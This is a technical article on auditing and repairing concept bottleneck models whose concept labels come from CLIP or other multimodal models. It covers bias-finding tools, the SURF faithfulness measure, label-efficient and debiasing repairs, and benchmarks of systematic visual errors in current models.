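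On datasets with known biases, the tool retrieved ten photos for each suspected bias and was scored on the share that showed it. It scored 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, as two earlier methods did. On NICO++, a harder dataset of objects in unusual settings, it scored 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. It also found biases that nobody had labelled. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and 15% are underwater. The class "bridegroom" is associated with East Asian cultural settings, and "ice skating rink" in another dataset is associated with New York City.

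The tool found an average of 2.45 biases per class, but this number means little by itself. The threshold is relative to the other concepts, so the tool will report something for almost any class. The model may also not have learned a bias that is in the photos, so the auditor still has to remove the sand and see whether the scores change.

*ConceptScope* acknowledges that its concepts are limited to what CLIP encodes. Its concept detection was weaker for textures and facial emotions than for objects. If CLIP doesn't distinguish a charpai from other beds, the tool can't report that charpais are missing or always appear in the same kind of room.

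### Rebuild the output from the explanation

For an explanation of an existing classifier, the auditor also has to check faithfulness to the model. Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called SURF, which requires the classifier's last-layer features, its outputs and the explanation method. They rebuild the total for each class from the explanation alone:

rebuilt total for class i = Σ α(i,k) · p(i,k)

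Here p(i,k) is the strength of class i's concept k in the image's features, and α(i,k) is the importance that the explanation gives it. They convert the rebuilt totals into probabilities and compare them with the classifier's:

error = ½ · Σ |model's probability for class i − rebuilt probability for class i|

The error runs from 0 to 1. If the model gives crow, gull and cormorant probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the error is 0.2, even though crow has the highest probability in both. A second version of the measure compares the totals directly.

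SURF was tested by replacing parts of a perfect explanation, made of the classifier's own last-layer weights, with random numbers. With random importances, SURF's error rose from 0 to 0.862. An older measure still gave this explanation a perfect score because that measure ignores the importances. Another older measure gave a completely random explanation a better score than the perfect one.

They then compared seven methods, each with five concepts per class, on a classifier for 101 kinds of objects.

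| Method | SURF error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. Four of them nearly always reproduce the model's top class, so checking only the top class would miss most of the problem. The ranking can also depend on the number of concepts. HU-MCD, which uses SAM's segments, beat MCD in its developers' deletion test, but under SURF it beats MCD only when both methods use few concepts.

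Some of the large errors arise because the measure is strict. Most of these methods find a class's concepts using only photos of that class, but SURF applies those concepts to photos of every class. An explanation of "crow" may describe crows fairly well and still give an inaccurate total for "crow" on a photo of a chair.

SURF works only for a model's final layer. Kumar and Ahuja didn't apply it to CBMs, where the full list of contributions already reproduces the output. But an auditor could apply the same error formula to the shortened list that users see, by adding up only the displayed contributions. A low error wouldn't show that the concept names are correct, as the example of the strainer with the concept "a hat" showed.

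### Can CLIP audit CLIP?

Several of these tests use one pretrained model to evaluate another, or use a model to evaluate itself. *ConceptScope* takes its concepts from CLIP, uses CLIP's cosine similarity to decide which of them define a class, and in one check uses CLIP's similarity scores as a proxy for ground truth. The correlation of 0.71 in that check is evidence that the tool's scores match CLIP's, but not that either set is correct. Its tests against human labels are better evidence of accuracy.

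The circularity can hide the bias an auditor is looking for. Suppose CLIP associates "nurse" with women. Covering a woman's face then lowers the image's cosine similarity to "nurse", which makes the face look necessary for recognising a nurse. If the effect is large enough, the tool will treat a woman's face as part of the class and not report it as a bias.

Repeating the analysis doesn't help if every repetition uses the same encoder. *ConceptScope* got stable results from four separately trained autoencoders, but all four learned from CLIP's features. Using other models as judges helps only if they make different errors. Agarwal and colleagues use Grounding DINO and SAM to find the object and GPT-4o to decide whether two classes look alike. If the detector misses an unusual stove, the test may treat the stove as background.

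Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Caption-Driven Explainability*, try to subtract CLIP's bias. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits in which every five was red and every eight was green, then moved parts of it into CLIP's image encoder. Instead of reading the new cosines directly, they measured how much the cosines changed. This correctly showed that the classifier relied on colour. If CLIP favours a caption by a constant amount b, the amount cancels:

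(b + effect of the classifier) − b = effect of the classifier

But the bias doesn't cancel if it changes size when the new parts go in. After Koller and colleagues retrained the classifier on grey digits, the combined model still matched some grey digits with captions about red or green. The subtraction also can't be used to audit CLIP itself, because no other model's effect would remain.

The random-word test, the domain discriminator and SURF avoid this circularity only because they don't judge whether a concept's name fits the picture. A person has to judge that, preferably someone familiar with the homes, clothes or symptoms in the photos. They can do this without a labelled dataset by looking at a few dozen photos that the tests flag.

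The results above all come from research models and benchmark images, not from audits of systems in real use. An outside auditor of a system in use may get only its predictions and concept scores. With these, the auditor can run the photo-editing test and compare the scores with a second extractor's, but the other tests need more cooperation from the system's owner.

| Test | Access needed | Distortions it can catch |
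|---|---|---|
| Random words | Training photos, class labels, permission to retrain | Concept names that add nothing to accuracy |
| Domain discriminator | Concept photos, photos in use, the network's features | Concepts learned from photos unlike those in use |
| Editing one thing | Concept scores for submitted photos | Reliance on background, apparent gender or the wrong body part |
| Second extractor | Photos, vocabulary, concept scores | Errors that the two extractors don't share |
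| *ConceptScope* | Training photos with class labels | Settings, objects or cultures tied to one class |
| SURF | Last-layer features, outputs, explanations | Explanations that don't account for the model's output |

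## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

The best-supported repair is to have people label a few hundred images, which is a small part of the work that CLIP took over. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues measured how much a sample of that size helps.

### A few hundred human labels

Their model, VH-CBM, ignores CLIP's text scores and keeps only its image vectors. People label the concepts in a small sample of photos. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from known ones nearby, then extends the labels to all other photos. How much photo a tells the model about photo b depends on the distance between their vectors:

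K(a,b) = α² · exp(−‖z(a) − z(b)‖² / 2ρ²)

Here z is the image vector, and the model learns α and ρ for each concept. At a distance of ρ, the influence is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is 1%. For a stove unlike any in the sample, the score falls toward an average value and the uncertainty rises. An explanation could then leave open whether the image shows a stove, instead of listing "NOT a stove".

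Debole and colleagues started with labels for 40 random photos and added 60 photos' worth in each of five rounds, for a total of 340 photos' worth. In each round they drew 95 photos and requested only the labels the model was least certain about. Labelling whole photos at random worked nearly as well, so the selection step is optional.

| Concept AUC | Shapes3d | CelebA | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
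| Best of three VLM-labelled CBMs | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary CBM, 340 labelled photos | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP's image vectors | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3's image vectors | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary CBM, all photos labelled | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

On three of the four datasets, an ordinary CBM with 340 labelled photos beats all three VLM-labelled models. On CelebA, VH-CBM adds very little to that, so most of the gain there comes from the labels rather than the Gaussian process. The DINOv3 row is also encouraging because DINOv3 learned its image features without captions, so skewed captions can't distort them, although a skewed collection of photos still can.

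Judging 340 photos on each of the 112 bird concepts takes 38,080 judgements, or about 53 hours at five seconds each. VH-CBM also needs the image vectors, so it can't be used with systems that return only scores.

The repair only partly works on faces, where concept AUC is still 0.10 lower than with full labelling and the scores mix concepts much more. Debole and colleagues report no results by group. If a group appears in 10% of photos and a concept appears in 20% of that group's photos, a random sample of 340 will contain about seven such photos, so anyone who cares about that group should sample it deliberately. If experts miss erythema on dark skin, VH-CBM will carry the omission over to similar photos.

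### Learning less from doubtful labels

Changing the training loss requires no new labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method for training language models on human preferences. Its loss, called CPO, assumes only that each concept label is better than the model's own guess, whereas the usual loss treats every label as correct. At each step the model draws a guess from its predicted probabilities, and it learns only if the guess differs from the label.

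Let p be the probability the model gives to the label. The usual loss pulls the model toward the label with strength 1 − p. A guess differs from the label with probability 1 − p, so CPO's average pull is (1 − p)².

Suppose 60% of the labels for a certain kind of photo are "boat". With the usual loss, the model's probability of "boat", b, settles at 0.60. With CPO it settles where 0.6 · (1 − b)² = 0.4 · b², at b = 0.55, so the model is less confident but gives the same answer. If the extractor labels every photo of water "boat", both losses push b toward 1, so CPO can't detect this kind of systematic error.

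The experiments don't test for one either. Penaloza and colleagues flipped some of the human labels for bird images, more often where the annotators had been less certain. With these noisy labels, CPO raised class accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3% and concept AUC from 0.876 to 0.913. It also helped on the bird data without added noise. CPO needs no extra parameters and very little extra computation. On CelebA, class accuracy rose, but concept AUC fell slightly, from 0.873 to 0.857.

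Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate how uncertain each label from a language model is and account for it in training. This should help where the estimated uncertainty is high, but a model that labelled every woman in scrubs a nurse, with low uncertainty each time, would still look reliable.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, go after leakage instead. For each concept they add a penalty of

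[ (I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y)) / H(y) ]²

where I(ĉ;y) is the information that the predicted score carries about the class, I(c;y) is the information in the concept's label, and H(y) is the entropy of the classes. The penalty reduces leakage relative to the label, but the image labels come from CLIP. If CLIP's score for "nurse" already contains gender, the penalty treats gender as part of the concept and even rewards the model for keeping it.

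### Taking out a known bias

Someone who knows what the bias is can try to remove it directly. An older method, from Chuang, Jampani and colleagues in 2023, projects the bias out of CLIP's embeddings. In its simplest form, take the text vector t for "nurse" and a direction v of length 1 that separates "a woman" from "a man", and compute

t′ = t − (t·v) · v

As an invented example, suppose t·v is 0.07 and images have a component along v of 0.1 for women and −0.1 for men. This direction then adds 0.07 · 0.2 = 0.014 to the gap between the two scores, which equals the whole gap in the earlier nurse example. After the projection, t′·v is zero, so that part of the gap disappears. The method needs a few prompts and doesn't change CLIP's weights. But it removes only the component along v, so gender information in other directions remains. It also removes information that a concept such as "beard"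 should keep.

Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, accept that CLIP's scores are entangled. The scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so their method merges such concepts into a few nodes. With every concept score z scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

node = Σ a(j) · z(j) + Σ b(j,l) · min(z(j), z(l)) + Σ c(j,l) · max(z(j), z(l))

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts score high, and the maximum is high if either does. A second layer of the same kind turns the nodes into class scores. To remove a concept, the method sets every weight that involves it to zero, including those for pairs, and scales up the rest to add up to 1 again.

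In an invented example, someone removes "water" from a water-bird node defined as 0.5 · (webbed feet) + 0.2 · (water) + 0.3 · min(webbed feet, water).

| Photo | Webbed feet | Water | Node before | Node after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on water | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Duck on land | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The repair works perfectly here only because the score for webbed feet is the same in both photos. If CLIP gave the duck on land 0.5 for webbed feet, the repaired node would also be 0.5, and the background would still affect the prediction through the webbed-feet score.

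Kazmierczak and colleagues compared several methods on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background, and CelebA, where it is gender. Group-DRO trains the model to improve on the group where it performs worst, and requires a group label for every training photo.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 84.6% | 46.5 ± 2.9% | 89.2% | 23.9 ± 2.7% |
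| Projection | 88.5% | 58.8 ± 3.7% | 91.7% | 32.0 ± 3.3% |
| Projection, calibrated | 88.6% | 64.1 ± 2.1% | 89.4% | 11.4 ± 4.2% |
| Concept removal | 89.5% | 68.3 ± 10.1% | 92.4% | 37.8 ± 12.0% |
| Group-DRO | 82.1% | 67.3 ± 9.5% | 85.5% | 47.2 ± 3.2% |

Concept removal performs better than projection, but their error ranges overlap, so the order could easily change with another set of runs. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was lower with calibrated projection than with no repair. Even Group-DRO misclassifies more than half of that group.

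Kazmierczak and colleagues count it as an advantage that concept removal needs no group labels, but they took the list of concepts to remove from the dataset definitions. In practice, someone has to know what the shortcut is, and the vocabulary has to contain a name for it. Projection also requires someone to know the shortcut, but it needs only a prompt for it, not an entry in the vocabulary.

Removal worked better here than it did for Tong and colleagues, whose CBM stayed biased after they deleted its gendered concepts and retrained it. Vocabulary size may explain the difference. The CHOQOLATE experiments use at most a few hundred concepts, compared with nearly 2,000 in the other study, so there are fewer ways to reconstruct a deleted score from the remaining ones.

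The method also needs a small vocabulary. The number of weights in each node is the square of the number of concepts, which is about 51,000 for 226 concepts and 20 million for the 4,505 concepts of the label-free CBM. With only eight nodes to classify 200 bird species, accuracy was 34.2%, though no rival method limited to eight dimensions exceeded 35.8%. Since no weight is negative, explanations can't contain entries such as "NOT black wings".

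### Names from the model's own features

A vocabulary written in advance may include concepts that the model never uses. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* with language-anchored decomposition (LAD), which explains an existing classifier without changing it.

A language model first proposes 25 concepts for a class. To locate them, LAD draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on the photo, typically 49 points, and records CLIP's cosine between each circled photo and each concept. The results form a matrix S, with a row for every location and a column for every concept. If A contains the classifier's own features at the same locations, LAD looks for a matrix W without negative entries such that

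A ≈ S · Wᵀ

Each column of W is the pattern in the classifier's features that goes with one named concept. For a new photo, LAD keeps W fixed and computes the concept amounts from the classifier's features, without using CLIP again.

On 500 ImageNet classes, LAD scored 0.902 in a test that deletes the top concepts and measures how much the prediction suffers. FACE, the best method that doesn't name its concepts, scored 0.939. When Akash and colleagues learned S freely instead of taking it from CLIP, LAD's score fell to 0.507. On retinal photos, LAD did better than FACE, scoring 0.954 against 0.863. Fitting a class takes 0.03 seconds, plus about 15 seconds for the vocabulary.

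Akash and colleagues argue that the classifier's features determine which concepts are kept, and that this reduces CLIP's biases. This is true for a concept that CLIP scatters over the photo at random, but not for one that it reliably puts in the wrong place. If CLIP locates "boat" on the water, the features of water will fit the "boat" column very well, and the explanation will include "boat". The deletion test can't rule out this error, because it shows only that the pattern matters to the classifier, not that its name is right.

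PCBM-ReD, which Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) present in *Concepts from Representations*, builds a new CBM out of CLIP's features. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring directions in them, one language model describes the photos that activate each direction most, and another turns the descriptions into concepts and rates them. An algorithm keeps the concepts whose text vectors best rebuild the image vectors. The concept scores are the weights in

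image vector ≈ w(1) · (concept 1) + w(2) · (concept 2) + …

with only a few weights allowed to differ from zero. The model throws away whatever the sum doesn't capture.

Across 11 datasets, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% class accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the same features and 85.72% for LaBo. In a study with 39 volunteers, its explanations got better ratings than ones built from a language model's prior knowledge of the class. Gong and colleagues expect the method to produce weaker concepts for specialist images, such as those of skin tumours, that general models can't describe precisely.

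The pipeline's rating prompt seems risky for an audit. It specifies concepts that are free of shortcuts, so backgrounds tend to drop out of the vocabulary. But a background such as water is still encoded in CLIP's image vector, and the decomposition may attribute it to "webbed feet". The explanation then looks cleaner even though the model still uses the shortcut.

### Will stronger models solve the problem?

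Most of these repairs try to get better results from CLIP. It might be simpler to replace its labels with those of a better model. De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label about 1,000 photos for each concept, at $0.14 per concept. Naming each concept cost another $0.02, so the total for 2,648 ImageNet concepts is roughly $420. They saved money by showing the model 25 photos at once in a grid, which made the labels slightly less accurate.

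De Santis and colleagues' concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's bird labels with an AUC of 90%. The concepts have no human labels, so this score measures agreement with GPT-4.1. The model also produced unclear terms related to skin tone when naming concepts for moles. The researchers suspect that it gave too much weight to the highlighted skin around the moles.

Current models are much stronger, but they still make visual mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four similar ones. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved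 its consistent accuracy by only 3.1 points on vision, compared with 42.4 on mathematical and algorithmic tasks.

Whether errors repeat matters most for a concept layer. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.9% correctly at least once in four tries. If its errors were random, four tries would nearly always include a correct answer. Almost all of its errors are therefore systematic, and asking again and taking a vote won't remove them. Asking other models may not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant in one group of spatial questions.

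These figures overstate the problem for ordinary concepts, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong at least once. But even a low error rate can be a problem when a concept is rare. If a labeller is wrong about 1% of photos and the concept appears in 1% of them, half of its "yes" answers are false.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also finds consistent weaknesses in current models. Neither benchmark breaks down its results by the gender, skin tone, region or income of the people in the photos, and no published test of a current model as a concept labeller appears to do so either. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models label a Nepali kitchen as well as a Dutch one.

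The argument for waiting is that the labels keep getting better without any work by the system's designer. The share of question groups with consistently correct answers rose from 83.4% with GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators rechecked 2,972 difficult ImageNet photos, with GPT-4o's answer among the anonymous suggestions. They accepted it about half the time, either alone or alongside an earlier label. GPT-4o, now an old model, was already useful for flagging doubtful labels.

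Waiting for a stronger labeller doesn't fix leakage, though. On the coloured shapes, even concepts learned from correct labels let the class layer use information beyond their names. A stronger labeller also doesn't add missing words to the vocabulary, and it can introduce new errors, as GPT-5.5 did with misleading backgrounds when it checked SAM 3's outlines.

Designs that tolerate bad labels are useful in the meantime, especially VH-CBM, which estimates its own uncertainty. But these designs have mostly been built to tolerate random errors, and strong models increasingly make systematic ones. It makes sense to use the best labeller available and have people look for where it is consistently wrong.

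### What to try first

**With some human labels**, the first repair to try is a simple linear classifier for each concept, trained on frozen image features. Holding out part of the labels lets a team measure recall and false alarms for each group. On CelebA and the skin lesions, these classifiers did about as well as VH-CBM when both used DINOv3. VH-CBM is the next step if the classifiers aren't good enough or if users need to see the uncertainty. CPO makes sense for training a whole network on human labels with scattered mistakes. CHILI requires outlines of the concepts.

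**Without labels**, a current multimodal model can label about 1,000 photos per concept without being given the class. People should then check the photos on which it disagrees with CLIP, plus a random sample of the rest, because the two models may share errors. This takes a few days and produces the human labels for the first route. If the bias is already known, projection takes the least work to try, followed by a check on the worst-off group. The top-k filter described earlier also needs no group labels, but adversarial training needs them.

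**Without access to the extractor**, nobody can correct the scores at their source. Someone who has the scores and class labels can still train a new classifier, using the top-k filter or CHOQOLATE, and remove concepts that fail an audit. Someone who can change only the display can remove those concepts from the explanations. The classifier will still use them, so the display should include a notice that they are omitted.
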